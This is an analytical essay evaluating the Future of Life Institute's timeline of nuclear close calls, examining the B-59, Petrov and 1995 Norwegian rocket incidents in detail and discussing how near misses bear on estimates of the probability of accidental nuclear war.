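# The Future of Life Institute's timeline of nuclear close calls as evidence about accidents with dangerous technologies

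## What the timeline lists and what it claims

A nuclear close call, or near miss, is an incident that might have led to the use or detonation of a nuclear weapon but did not. The known cases go back to the 1950s and include bomber crashes, a faulty computer chip, and a moonrise that a radar station reported as a missile attack. They matter chiefly as evidence about accidental nuclear war, which no government sets out to start and which begins through malfunction, error or misunderstanding. No such war has happened, so anyone estimating how likely one is has to rely largely on close calls.

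The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014, tries to steer powerful technologies away from extreme, large-scale risks. It now calls itself the world's oldest and largest AI think tank, but it has also covered nuclear weapons since its early years. On 23 February 2016 it published *Accidental Nuclear War* by Ariel Conn (2016), an interactive timeline of close calls that is also available in Chinese, French, German, Polish, Russian and Spanish.

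Most of the entries paraphrase or quote four earlier collections: the work of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group; the website Nuclear Files; Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*, a history of American nuclear weapons accidents; and the magazine Mother Jones. The four overlap a good deal. Mother Jones' *That Time We Almost Nuked North Carolina* (2014) draws on Schlosser's book, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) cites the book for at least five incidents. Tegmark's *$50,000 Award to Stanislav Petrov for helping avert WWIII* (2018), FLI's announcement of its award to the Soviet officer, repeats several of the Union's sentences almost word for word. Where these sources agree, they may therefore be repeating a single account.

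### Kinds of close call

A barrier is any technical or human check that must fail before an error becomes a catastrophe. The closeness of an incident is the probability, given that it occurred, that it would have ended in nuclear use. This probability depends on how many barriers were left and how reliable they were. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, only one or two things went wrong in most past incidents, and many of those incidents posed no serious risk in themselves. The Union worries that such failures are routine and that several could coincide in a crisis.

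One entry in the timeline is a false alarm, meaning a warning of attack when no attack is under way. Alan Phillips describes it in a list of twenty mishaps published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation. Around midnight on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a military centre in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a bear climbing the fence and took it for an intruder. He shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm, which rang automatically at other bases in the area. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, and it sounded the klaxon that signalled nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots knew that no drills took place at that level of readiness, so they believed that a world war had begun. A call to Duluth revealed the mistake, and a man raced out in a car to stop the aircraft as they started down the runway. Scott Sagan adds in Racket's *The Duluth, Minnesota,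 Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War* that the man was shouting "Don't launch!" Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety* is Phillips's preferred source.

A phone call and a car stopped the aircraft. If they had failed, at least one more barrier remained, because the aircraft were interceptors, built to shoot down bombers, and would have found no Soviet bombers.

Other false alarms begin in early-warning systems, which are the satellites, radars and command centres that detect missile launches and report them up the chain of command. On 9 November 1979 a technician put a training tape into a working computer, and screens at American command posts showed what looked like a full-scale Soviet attack. Bomber crews prepared for take-off. Officials called off the alert after six minutes because the satellites showed no missiles. The barrier was a second, independent sensor and enough time to check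 it.

Launch on warning takes away time to check whether an alarm is false. Under this policy, a country fires its missiles once it detects an attack. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *No Launch on Warning* specifies that this happens before any incoming warhead has exploded. A government that waits for an explosion will find out if the alarm was false, but it risks losing its own missiles if the alarm was true. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, spent much of his career studying the danger of launching on a false alarm. One of his studies was so highly classified that nobody has managed to find it, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that collects declassified documents.

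Two of the best-known entries are also false alarms. In the Petrov incident of 26 September 1983, a Soviet duty officer dismissed a satellite report of five American missiles. In the Yeltsin incident of 25 January 1995, a Norwegian research rocket set off a Russian nuclear alert.

Sometimes the sensors work and the event is real, but one side misreads the other's actions. The timeline's main example is the Soviet submarine B-59, whose captain, by some accounts, wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo on 27 October 1962 because he mistook American signalling charges for an attack. Phillips gives an earlier case from the Suez crisis of 1956, when an American headquarters in Europe received four alarming reports in one night, including unidentified aircraft over Turkey and a Soviet fleet on the move. The aircraft were actually swans, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

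Second sensors are little help against misreadings of this kind, because there really is something to detect. Knowledge of the other side's intentions helps, as does a rule that no one person can fire alone. Phillips also explains how a false alarm can turn into a misreading. One side raises its readiness while it checks a warning, the other side sees this and responds, and the response seems to confirm the original warning.

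Control over weapons can be lost without any warning of attack, true or false. On 23 October 2010, a launch centre at Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear-armed missiles for most of an hour because of a badly installed circuit card. The fault sent no launch order, but Blair pointed out at the time that it left the launch centres unable to detect and cancel an unauthorised attempt to fire. A catastrophe would still have required somebody or something to make such an attempt in that hour and get past whatever other locks remained.

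The entry on Richard Nixon's depression concerns the danger that a president with perfectly working equipment gives a terrible order, and the only barrier is other people's willingness to refuse or delay. It is doubtful how much of a barrier there was. James Schlesinger, Nixon's last defence secretary, recalled telling the military not to act on any White House order that had not come through him, and to send it to him instead. The Pentagon's own history, the OSD Historical Office's *Two Presidents, Three Secretaries of Defense*, reports this recollection and President Ford's anger about it. But according to History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media*, no document or other official supports the story, and there is no evidence that Nixon or his staff prepared to use force to stay in office. This leaves a dangerous condition that lasted for some time, and it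 is hard to say how close a call it was because there was no particular moment when an order nearly went out.

It can be hard to judge how close even a well-documented event came to nuclear war. In June 1980 a faulty chip made American displays show incoming Soviet missiles. According to Mother Jones, the national security adviser was woken at about 2:30 in the morning and readied forces for massive retaliation. Phillips agrees that preparations began, but adds that the false alarm was not hard to recognise, because the numbers on the screens made no sense.

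### What FLI claims

Conn makes four claims around the list, and they need different kinds of evidence.

Conn writes that accidental nuclear war "has almost happened many times already". Max Tegmark, FLI's president, went further in the 2018 announcement, saying the weapons had "nearly been unleashed by mistake dozens of times". FLI's own sources are more guarded about how close the incidents came to war. The Union remarks that many were not seriously risky in themselves, and Phillips allows that the probability of war on any one of his twenty occasions may have been small. A long list of incidents could include only a few very narrow escapes.

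Conn writes that with thousands of weapons on hair-trigger alert, "an accident is bound to occur eventually". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Frequently Asked Questions about Hair-Trigger Alert* explains that missiles on this kind of alert are ready for launch within minutes of a decision. Conn's prediction depends on how probability accumulates over time, and the list alone is not enough to establish it.

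Conn also calls the list "likely very incomplete", reasoning that it contains only America's declassified events and that nothing is known of close calls in the other eight nuclear countries. That reasoning is wrong as stated, because the list includes incidents involving a Soviet submarine (B-59), a Soviet officer (Petrov) and a Russian president (Yeltsin). The list is still very likely incomplete. Petrov told the BBC in *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that he kept silent for ten years because he thought the failure shameful for the Soviet army. The public learned of the incident only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. American records also have gaps. The Pentagon has long counted no more than 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons, but in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023), Schlosser calls its list inaccurate and says it omits key events.

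Finally, Conn holds that the risk "is only growing", because the United States and Russia are upgrading their arsenals and new weapons bring new ways to fail. Some evidence supports this. Phillips notes that new warning systems are especially prone to false alarms, and the moonrise caused one in long-range radar in its early days. But other changes have removed hazards. The United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air in 1968, after one crashed in Greenland, and after the 1979 scare it built a separate site for running test tapes. Conn does not weigh the new hazards against the old ones, which would be necessary to show that risk is growing overall. The number of weapons has also fallen. Conn's text now gives 12,700 worldwide, against the 15,000 that the disarmament campaigner Beatrice Fihn cited in FLI's 2018 announcement, so FLI has evidently revised the page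 since 2016. This decline does not guarantee fewer accidents, but it hardly supports the claim that the risk is "only growing".

### How FLI's members ranked the incidents

Below the timeline, nine FLI members say which close call scared them most, and their answers vary widely. Tegmark and Lucas Perry chose B-59, and Victoria Krakovna ranked it equal with the Petrov incident. Meia Chita-Tegmark chose the bear. Conn chose Nixon's depression because it could happen to any president at any time. David Stanley chose the 50 missiles, which he thought could have led to an actual launch rather than a false alarm. Anthony Aguirre chose all the incidents around the Cuban missile crisis instead of a single one, reasoning that when tensions rise, unfortunate coincidences become much more likely to combine into something serious. Tegmark drew a similar lesson from B-59, where misunderstandings that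 were harmless on their own came together.

Janos Kramar was one of two members who put a number on how close an incident came to disaster. He leaned towards the Yeltsin incident as the scariest, guessing that many of the other close calls would not have grown into all-out nuclear war. If that guess was wrong, he thought B-59 was the scariest, because two of the three officers whose consent was needed had agreed to fire, and he put the chance of disaster at about 25%. He doesn't show how he reached that figure. A crude way to get a similar one is to infer from the two-to-one split that each officer had a two-thirds chance of consenting. The probability that all three consent is then (2/3)³ = 8/27, or about 30%. This calculation assumes that three men in one submarine decided independently and that two of them really did agree.

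Richard Mallah chose the Petrov incident because Petrov "recalls his decision to override official processes as 50/50". But in the BBC interview, Petrov put the odds at 50-50 and admitted that he had never been absolutely sure the alarm was false, which sounds like a judgement about whether missiles were coming rather than about his decision. He could have thought the alarm as likely true as false and still been quite settled on not reporting it, or been sure about the alarm and undecided about reporting it. A report would not have amounted to a launch either, since his superiors still had to decide. The figure is therefore poor evidence that the world had an even chance of nuclear war that night, although Petrov did believe that any of his colleagues would have raised the alarm.

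### Awards and diplomacy

FLI later honoured the two men at the centre of these stories. On 27 October 2017, in London, it gave its first Future of Life Award, worth $50,000, to the family of Vasili Arkhipov, the officer said to have refused consent on B-59. Tegmark called him "arguably the most important person in modern history", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award 2017* (2017). Petrov's award, also $50,000, followed in New York on 26 September 2018. He had died the year before, so his daughter Elena, who had learned only in 1998 what he did, accepted it. His son missed the ceremony because the American embassy had delayed his visa.

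Both awards credit one man with stopping a war. Neither man seems to have seen it that way. Arkhipov's daughter said he never considered his actions heroic, and Petrov used to say he was just doing his job. The story has also changed slightly in retelling, and the *FLI October 2022 Newsletter* (2022) refers to the torpedo on B-59 as "nuclear missiles". In 2018, Fihn drew a less comfortable lesson from Petrov's case: "We cannot continue relying on luck and heroes to safeguard humanity."

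Diplomats still cite the same incidents. On 1 May 2026, during the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the United Nations, the Buddhist organisation Soka Gakkai International and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies held a side event on the lessons of close calls. George-Wilhelm Gallhofer, Austria's director for disarmament, described Cuba, Petrov and the 1995 rocket as occasions when deterrence had almost failed, and said "luck is not a security strategy", according to Inter Press Service's *Nuclear ‘Close-Calls’ Prove Deterrence No Guarantee for Peace* (2026). Two researchers there were more cautious about the lessons. Yanliang Pan of the Martin Center observed that humans had been in control during these close calls, so human control is not a sufficient safeguard by itself. Sarah Bidgood of the University of California doubted that another scare on the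 scale of the Cuban crisis would revive arms control. She argued that leaders tend to read a close call as confirming what they already think about nuclear weapons, and that a leader who values the weapons may want more of them afterwards.

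## How close three famous incidents came

Historians and weapons experts disagree about which barriers to nuclear use remained when the danger passed in the B-59, Petrov and Norwegian rocket incidents. Their evidence is thin because few Soviet or Russian documents on the three cases are public.

### B-59, 27 October 1962

In the best-known version, American warships enforcing the blockade of Cuba had hunted B-59 for two days when they began dropping practice depth charges, small explosives that signal a submarine to surface. The crew had no contact with Moscow. Captain Valentin Savitsky decided that war had begun and ordered his men to prepare their one nuclear torpedo, shouting "We will die, but we will sink them all". He needed the consent of two other officers to fire it. They were Ivan Maslennikov, the political officer, and Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who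 was aboard. Maslennikov agreed, Arkhipov refused, and the submarine surfaced.

Conditions on board were almost certainly dreadful. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, Arkhipov recalled temperatures of 50°C in the compartments and over 60°C around the diesel engines, with so much carbon dioxide that men fainted. The explosions were also louder than Washington intended. John Peterson, a lieutenant on the destroyer Beale, said in 2002 that his crew resented the order to use only practice charges. According to a press account republished by the National Security Archive, they stuffed hand grenades into toilet-roll tubes, which held the pins down until the cardboard fell apart near the hull. The State Department had told Moscow what the surfacing signal would be, but the submarine commanders later said they never received the message (National Security Archive, 2012).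 Peace News, a British pacifist newspaper, says instead that the message reached B-59 before it dived on 25 October.

Savitsky's actions are much less certain. The torpedo story first came from Vadim Orlov, who ran B-59's radio intercept unit. He told it to the journalist Alexander Mozgovoy, who published it in Komsomolskaya Pravda in 1995. Orlov made the story famous when he told it again at a conference in Havana in 2002.

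Arkhipov gave his only known public account in Moscow on 14 October 1997, when Savitsky was already dead. He did not mention his own part, and he used the word "nuclear" only when quoting the headline of Mozgovoy's article, which he called part of a plan to destroy the Soviet armed forces. He also described a different setting, in which B-59 had already surfaced, at night, when an American aircraft switched on its searchlights and fired its cannon past the boat. The light blinded Savitsky, who "physically could not give any orders". Arkhipov speculated that a commander might instinctively have ordered an emergency dive, and that once the boat was under water, nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been shooting at it or around it.

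The National Security Archive (2022), which published the talk in English, takes it as implicit confirmation that Savitsky could have used the torpedo. Its reconstruction draws heavily on Ryurik Ketov, whom the Archive's Svetlana Savranskaya interviewed in July 2012. By Ketov's account, Savitsky thought war had started and called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment blocked his way down the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Ketov was not there, however, as he commanded B-4, another submarine in the brigade.

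Two men on board, the torpedo unit commander Anatoly Leonenko and the navigator Viktor Mikhailov, confirm that Savitsky called for the torpedo, though neither saw the exchange on the tower. Peace News summarises their recollections from *Nuclear Folly*, Serhii Plokhy's history of the crisis. In this account Savitsky gave the order twice, once under water and again after the aircraft opened fire. The second time, he went down to the control room and ordered the torpedo prepared for tube 1, aimed at the destroyer Cony. The signals officer, following him, got stuck with his searchlight, which kept Arkhipov on the tower. When Cony flashed an apology for the aircraft's behaviour, Arkhipov shouted down to stop, and the crew closed the torpedo tube doors. Unlike in Ketov's version, the crew seem to have started carrying out the order.

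Neither version of the scene on the surface includes a vote. Savranskaya has said that two other officers would have had to confirm any order to fire. There may well have been a rule of joint consent, but such a rule would not show that three men conferred and split two to one. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a review of Plokhy's history, remarks that he does not confirm the vote. In a 2002 account, Orlov himself said only that Savitsky lost his temper and then calmed down. Any estimate that starts from the two-to-one split, as Kramar's seems to, relies on the least supported part of the story.

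The documents settle little. American deck logs record the depth charges and the surfacing, but the men who kept them could not know what was happening inside the submarine. A report that the Soviet commanders drafted in December 1962 does not mention any incident on B-59. The Archive infers that the commanders meant to keep it secret, though they might equally have left out something that seemed minor at the time. Sergey Radchenko, a historian of Soviet foreign policy, hoped that files released by the Russian defence ministry in 2022 would clarify Arkhipov's role. In Meduza's *Closer now than ever* (2024), he said that he found nothing and that this proves nothing either way.

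Radchenko, in *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Engelsberg Ideas), calls the evidence "contradictory oral history". He agrees with an unnamed historian that the chance of Savitsky's actions leading to nuclear war was "exceedingly small". Theodore Voorhees (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at Sea*, found many contradictions among nine published accounts. He concluded that nobody on the scene deserves to be called the man who saved the world, and that good luck does not explain the peaceful ending. By contrast, Plokhy, in *A nuclear crisis is closer than you think*, credits "sheer luck" for the outcome of the crisis as a whole.

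Some of this disagreement comes from confusing the probability of nuclear use with the probability of nuclear war. Firing a single torpedo would have counted as nuclear use, but Radchenko and the historian he quotes are discussing nuclear war, which would have required much further escalation. For the torpedo to be fired, Savitsky's order had to reach the torpedo crew and the other officers had to go along with it before anyone understood the American signals. The captains had oral instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if an attack holed the hull. The aircraft had not done that, although a captain who believed that war had begun might not have waited for it. After an explosion, Kennedy and Khrushchev would still have had to let the fighting escalate. Radchenko argues that Khrushchev regarded nuclear war as suicidal, but both leaders would have been reacting to a shock. Savranskaya (2005),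 in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, found that American forces did not know about this particular threat.

A frightened captain probably called for the torpedo. The testimony is too inconsistent to show how many of the later steps anyone took, so it doesn't strongly support either a probability like 25% or an "exceedingly small" one.

### Petrov, 26 September 1983

Stanislav Petrov was on duty in the early hours at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the Soviet Union's Oko early-warning satellites, when the system reported a missile launch from the United States and then four more. He reported it as a false alarm. In the popular version of the story, his decision was the only one that mattered, because Soviet leaders would have retaliated if he had passed the warning on as an attack.

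Chatham House, a London think tank, has reconstructed Petrov's reasoning, mostly from interviews he gave later. Other satellites in the system agreed with the first one, and bad weather prevented a visual check. But no radar had picked up any missiles, and five launches from a single base made little sense as the start of a war. The computer had also given the warning its highest reliability rating, which made Petrov more suspicious because a rating that high should not have been possible in those conditions. Later assessments attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflecting onto the satellites' infrared sensors.

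A retired general, Yuri Votintsev, made the incident public in his memoirs in the 1990s. Radchenko considers the evidence "a little bit unreliable", as he does the evidence about Arkhipov. Pavel Podvig, a leading expert on Russia's nuclear forces, sees no reason to doubt Petrov's account, but he objects to the claim that Petrov averted a war. A semi-official Russian history describes what may be the same episode, but dates it to July 1983. It adds that the defence minister had a stern conversation with the system's chief designer.

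He first argues that once the computer had classified a signal as a launch, it automatically sent an alarm up the chain of command, especially if it had counted more than one missile. On this account, Petrov could not have kept the warning from his superiors, and his call gave them his assessment of an alarm they already had. This step is less secure than the rest of the argument, because Chatham House quotes a joint work by Podvig, Geoffrey Forden and Theodore Postol that describes automatic transmission to the General Staff only as "possible".

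According to Podvig, at least three command centres above Petrov had to assess the alarm: those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Only those at the very top could decide to act, and Podvig is certain that someone along the way would have recognised the mistake.

That certainty is hard to share, given what had happened earlier the same month. On 1 September Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that they had mistaken for an American spy plane, killing all 269 people on board. The fighter pilot had reported flashing lights on the aircraft but still received the order to fire. Commanders would presumably have taken more care over a nuclear launch, which is a far bigger decision. Still, several people in the chain of command passed an error along instead of catching it.

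Podvig's most important claim is that Soviet planners had organised their forces to absorb an attack and then retaliate with whatever missiles and submarines survived, a posture known as deep second strike. The popular story assumes that the Soviet Union was ready to launch on warning, as the United States was, but geography made that practically impossible for the Soviets anyway. During the 1980s they were moving towards launch under attack, in which they would fire their intact missiles once the first warheads had exploded. This posture relies on the fact that even a well-coordinated strike cannot hit every target at once.

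Under either plan the Soviet Union would have waited for nuclear explosions on its own territory. Until then, the General Staff could have done no more than issue a preliminary command, which would have readied the forces to receive a launch order. Waiting for explosions is a much better barrier than three layers of officers, because a false alarm could fool all of them.

Bruce Blair, the former American launch officer, thought that Soviet leaders who had been told of an attack and had only minutes to decide would have retaliated rather than waited. They were primed to expect an attack. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, had started Operation RYaN, a worldwide search for signs of an American first strike, and by 1983 he was running the country. Chatham House says that the alarm "could very easily have resulted in retaliation", but it also accepts that Soviet posture was probably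 launch under attack, which makes "very easily" hard to defend.

Podvig describes what the system was built to do, whereas Blair was predicting how frightened people would use it. Leaders can break their own rules, so Blair could be right despite the doctrine. But Andropov and his generals would have had to abandon their plans within minutes because of five missiles that no radar could detect. That seems unlikely, though it is impossible to say how unlikely, and Podvig admits that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm or said nothing.

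Petrov did not know either. The system's designers were proud that computers rather than people made the assessment, and Podvig thinks it took courage to call headquarters and insist that the computer was wrong. If Podvig is right about the doctrine, Petrov probably prevented a preliminary command at most. That command would still have been dangerous in the autumn of 1983, because it would have brought Soviet forces one step closer to launching.

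### The Norwegian rocket, 25 January 1995

The third incident took place when relations between Russia and the West were fairly good. Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it looked like a Trident, an American missile launched from submarines. The Russian military worried that even a lone missile could begin a war, because a single nuclear explosion at high altitude could blind its radars just before the main attack.

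According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018), Norway's foreign ministry wrote to neighbouring countries on 21 December 1994 to announce a rocket launch between 15 January and 10 February. The scientists had launched 607 rockets since 1962, but this one was much bigger than the others, and the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. Chatham House reports competing explanations for this, either an error at the Russian foreign ministry or a letter lost in the post.

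In the popular version, Boris Yeltsin opened his nuclear briefcase, the Cheget, and had a few minutes to decide whether to fire. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) quotes Peter Pry, a former CIA official, calling this "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Joseph Cirincione, an American arms control expert, wrote in 2013 that Yeltsin's senior officers are believed to have told him he had to launch.

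The main evidence for this version is Yeltsin's statement the next day that he had used his black suitcase for the first time, immediately contacted the defence minister and the generals he needed, and followed the rocket's path from beginning to end. He did not mention any advice to launch.

Nikolai Sokov, who worked at the Soviet and then the Russian foreign ministry until 1992, agrees that the alarm reached the briefcase but considers it much less serious. In his account, computers classified the rocket as a combat missile and automatically activated the system all the way to the top. Officials assessed the situation and returned the alert level to normal within minutes, and the alert reportedly never reached launch crews at the missile bases. An officer at the early-warning station told the newspaper Izvestia in 1997 that the rocket was heading for Spitsbergen and required no extraordinary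 action. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, testified to Congress in 1996 that there had been "some sort of alert, not a full strategic alert".

Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin. He told Russia Matters that it probably stopped at the command centre of the early-warning army, and that people who knew the system had been very confident that the incident was not serious. He rated the danger at about 3 out of 10. He finds it "quite plausible" that somebody staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the following day. If so, Yeltsin was wrong when he said he had used the briefcase on the day of the launch. Chatham House concludes that it is not at all clear when Yeltsin became involved.

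Russian officials had reasons to exaggerate the alert, or even stage part of it, but those motives do not prove that anyone did. The war in Chechnya had damaged Russia's reputation as a military power, and on 27 January 1995 the newspaper Kommersant was already suggesting that Yeltsin had mentioned the briefcase to bring the West "to its senses". Within the armed forces, the Strategic Missile Forces wanted to take over parts of the early-warning system, and a dramatic alarm allowed the services that ran it to show Yeltsin how useful they were. The takeover did not begin until 1997. Sokov's more modest version, in which the briefcase really did activate, fits the same facts.

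Pry's ranking depends on how close opening the briefcase brought Russia to a launch. The Cheget is a communications device that transmits the president's permission. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel of the Soviet missile forces, said it was a mistake to think of it as a button that launches missiles. The military, starting with the crews at the General Staff's command posts, would still have had to carry out the launch. Russia's satellites were also monitoring the American missile fields and detected no attack. Podvig adds that the Russian system was not designed to launch anything in response to a single missile, and that its standard procedure was still to wait for explosions on Russian soil. Even if Yeltsin did everything he said he did, most of the barriers to a nuclear launch were still in place when the alert ended.

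## What a list of near misses shows about probability

In *Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 Chatham House report, Lewis, Williams and colleagues studied 13 cases from the Cuban missile crisis to the 2001–02 standoff between India and Pakistan. They included only cases in which someone contemplated using nuclear weapons and nearly did so through misjudgement, which excluded bomber crashes and similar accidents. For each case, they examined what had led to it and what had stopped it. They concluded that individuals had prevented nuclear use several times, often by disobeying protocol, and that inadvertent use was more probable than most people had believed, but they did not estimate the probability.

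The French strategist Bruno Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and reached the opposite conclusion. He found that those in charge of the weapons had, with rare exceptions, been responsible and prudent, and he rejects the idea that luck prevented nuclear war. The historian Francis Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, is nearly as sceptical and thinks there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

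Much of this disagreement is about what to expect next time. An officer's decision to overrule a computer counts as prudence rather than luck if most of his colleagues would have done the same. The choice of cases matters too. Lewis and colleagues left out the Berlin crisis of 1961 because both sides seemed to have escalated deliberately rather than by mistake. Because they chose mistakes that ended well, they were likely to find that someone had shown good judgement. The longer list has a different weakness, because officials could have been prudent in 47 of its 49 episodes and still have come very close to disaster in the other two.

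### Two ways to do the arithmetic

Suppose that incident i had closeness pᵢ, meaning the chance that it would have ended in nuclear use, and that the incidents were independent. The chance that at least one would have ended in nuclear use is then 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), where Π means multiplying the terms for all the incidents. Ten incidents at 0.1% each give about 1%. At 1% each they give about 10%, and at 10% each about 65%. The answer depends mostly on closeness, but a list gives only the number of incidents. Alan Phillips, who compiled the list of twenty mishaps, guessed that each might have carried a 1% chance of war, or even 10%, and that the Soviet side had about as many. For forty mishaps, those guesses give 33% and 99%.

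Real incidents also differ greatly in how dangerous they were. If nine incidents each had a 0.1% chance of ending in disaster and one had a 25% chance, which was Kramar's guess for the submarine B-59, the combined chance is about 26%, nearly all of it from B-59. Researching the few worst cases carefully is therefore more useful than adding another dozen minor ones to the list.

But every near miss that the world survived is also evidence that barriers hold. Suppose that all the incidents share the same closeness p, and that we start by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). The probability of surviving n incidents is (1 − p)ⁿ. Updating on n survivals gives p a probability density of (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ and an expected value of 1/(n + 2). Ten survivals lower the expected value from 50% to about 8%. That is still a loose estimate, with a 90% range from about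 0.5% to 24%.

On this second approach, a longer list means that incidents happen more often but also that each one was probably less dangerous, and these two effects nearly cancel out. With n incidents in 80 years, the annual risk is roughly n/80 × 1/(n + 2), or about 1% whether the list has ten entries or a thousand. The list then adds almost no evidence beyond the fact that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

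Both calculations rest on doubtful assumptions. It is implausible that every incident had the same p, since the list includes both a bear on a fence and a frightened submarine captain. Governments also repair faults after an incident, which should make a repeat less dangerous.

The barriers are not independent, because tension affects several of them at once. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair on how this worked in the American warning system. Its operators gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and any two of the three were enough for a high-confidence report of attack. In a crisis, intelligence would already point to an attack, so one faulty sensor could trigger such a report. A barrier that had stopped hundreds of errors in calm years might therefore have failed during a crisis.

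### Normal accidents and high reliability

Scott Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) tested two theories of accidents against the American nuclear record. The sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory holds that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. In a complex system, parts interact in ways the designers did not foresee, and in a tightly coupled one, a failure spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow also argued that extra safety devices can make things worse by adding complexity. High reliability theorists, who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, replied that organisations can run hazardous technology very safely if their leaders put safety first, duplicate critical parts, train constantly and learn from mistakes. Sagan concluded that the nuclear record fitted Perrow's theory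 better.

The false alarm of November 1979 fits both high reliability theory and normal accident theory. In the usual story, a technician loaded the wrong tape. In Sagan's version, quoted in a note in Lundgren's *What Are the Odds?* (2013), engineers were developing software for an upgraded computer system when a simulated Soviet attack was "inexplicably transferred" to the live displays. It appeared at the same time at Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon and another command post. A high reliability theorist would point to the quick satellite check and the separate test site built afterwards. A normal accident theorist would care more that testing, which is supposed to make a system safer, produced the alarm, and that the links between command posts spread it instantly. Moving the tests also didn't prevent the alarm caused by a faulty chip seven months later.

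Both sides can accept that the barriers held in 1979, but a single incident cannot settle whether they would hold against the next unforeseen fault. Counts of false alarms are more useful. According to the figures that Barrett and colleagues use, American sensors prompted 999 first-level reviews of a possible attack from 1977 to 1983. Six went to a second level, and none reached the conference at which the president decides whether to launch. This is good evidence that the system filtered out routine errors, but much weaker evidence about the later barriers, which were tested only six times and never during a crisis as serious as the Cuban missile crisis. With a uniform prior, six successes still leave a one in eight chance that the next such alarm gets through.

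### What gets onto the list

A selection effect is a distortion that arises when some incidents are more likely than others to be recorded, disclosed or survived. Secrecy is the obvious cause. In *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down* (2022), the forecaster Peter Wildeford counted ten serious incidents. A commenter pointed out that six were mainly American, three were Soviet or Russian and one was shared, which left none for any other nuclear state. That pattern probably reflects differences in archives more than differences in safety. Lewis and colleagues warn that their own cases may be a small fraction of the total, and that the lack of known Chinese or North Korean incidents is no reason for reassurance. American records are also hard to search, and Sagan thought he had found only a small fraction of the incidents.

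Storytelling has the opposite effect, making known incidents look closer to disaster than they were. Sergey Radchenko, writing in Engelsberg Ideas, says that historians have an incentive to dramatize uncertain findings because the public wants drama and clear lessons. He adds that historians feel they are acting responsibly when they warn people, and that nobody can later blame them for having missed the danger. Institutions can have their own reasons to exaggerate, as the Russian early-warning services did in 1995. But some biases lead people to play incidents down. Ward Wilson, a critic of nuclear deterrence, argued in Arms Control Wonk (2013) that faith in deterrence and fear of war had led scholars to notice deterrence's successes and explain away its failures.

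Exaggeration makes the famous cases, which contribute most of the calculated total, seem closer to disaster than they were. Secrecy mainly lowers the number of known incidents, and a hidden incident would change the estimate only if it came closer to disaster than the known ones. One such incident would be enough to change it, and nobody outside the governments concerned can rule that out.

Survival also creates a selection effect. If an incident had led to a war that killed nearly everyone, nobody would be left to list it, so anyone looking back will find that no incident led to such a war. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, accept that this makes the true risk higher than the historical frequency suggests. The effect is strong for wars that would leave few survivors but weak for limited nuclear use. If B-59 had fired its torpedo and the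 fighting had stopped there, historians would still have been alive to record it.

### Published estimates

Baum and colleagues, at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, have built perhaps the most complete model of the probability of nuclear war. It contains 14 scenarios in two branches. In one branch, a state knows it is not under nuclear attack and deliberately strikes first, usually after a crisis or a conventional war has escalated. In the other, a state wrongly believes it is under nuclear attack and retaliates. In the model, the annual rate of nuclear war is the rate of threatening events times the chance that one provokes a deliberate strike, plus the rate of false beliefs times the chance that one provokes a mistaken strike.

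They also assembled a dataset of 60 historical incidents, which they thought might be the largest available. They declined to calculate a probability because they would have needed to know how close each incident came to nuclear war. They cited the Chatham House report and Tertrais to show that experts disagree about this. They wrote that any figure would involve "considerable guesswork" and would probably be quite wrong.

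Several researchers have guessed at the probability of nuclear war. Martin Hellman, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, published an estimate in 2008. Barrett and colleagues published another in 2013, as did Lundgren. These estimates cover different routes to war, so they can differ without contradicting each other.

| Estimate | Route to war | Annual probability |
|---|---|---|
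| Hellman | A crisis like Cuba escalates to full-scale war | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Barrett and colleagues, launch possible at any time | The United States or Russia fires on a false alarm | 0.02% to 7%, median 0.9% |
| Barrett and colleagues, launch possible only in a crisis | The same | 0.001% to 5%, median 0.3% |
| Lundgren | Crises, mishaps and conventional wars during the Cold War | 2.1% |

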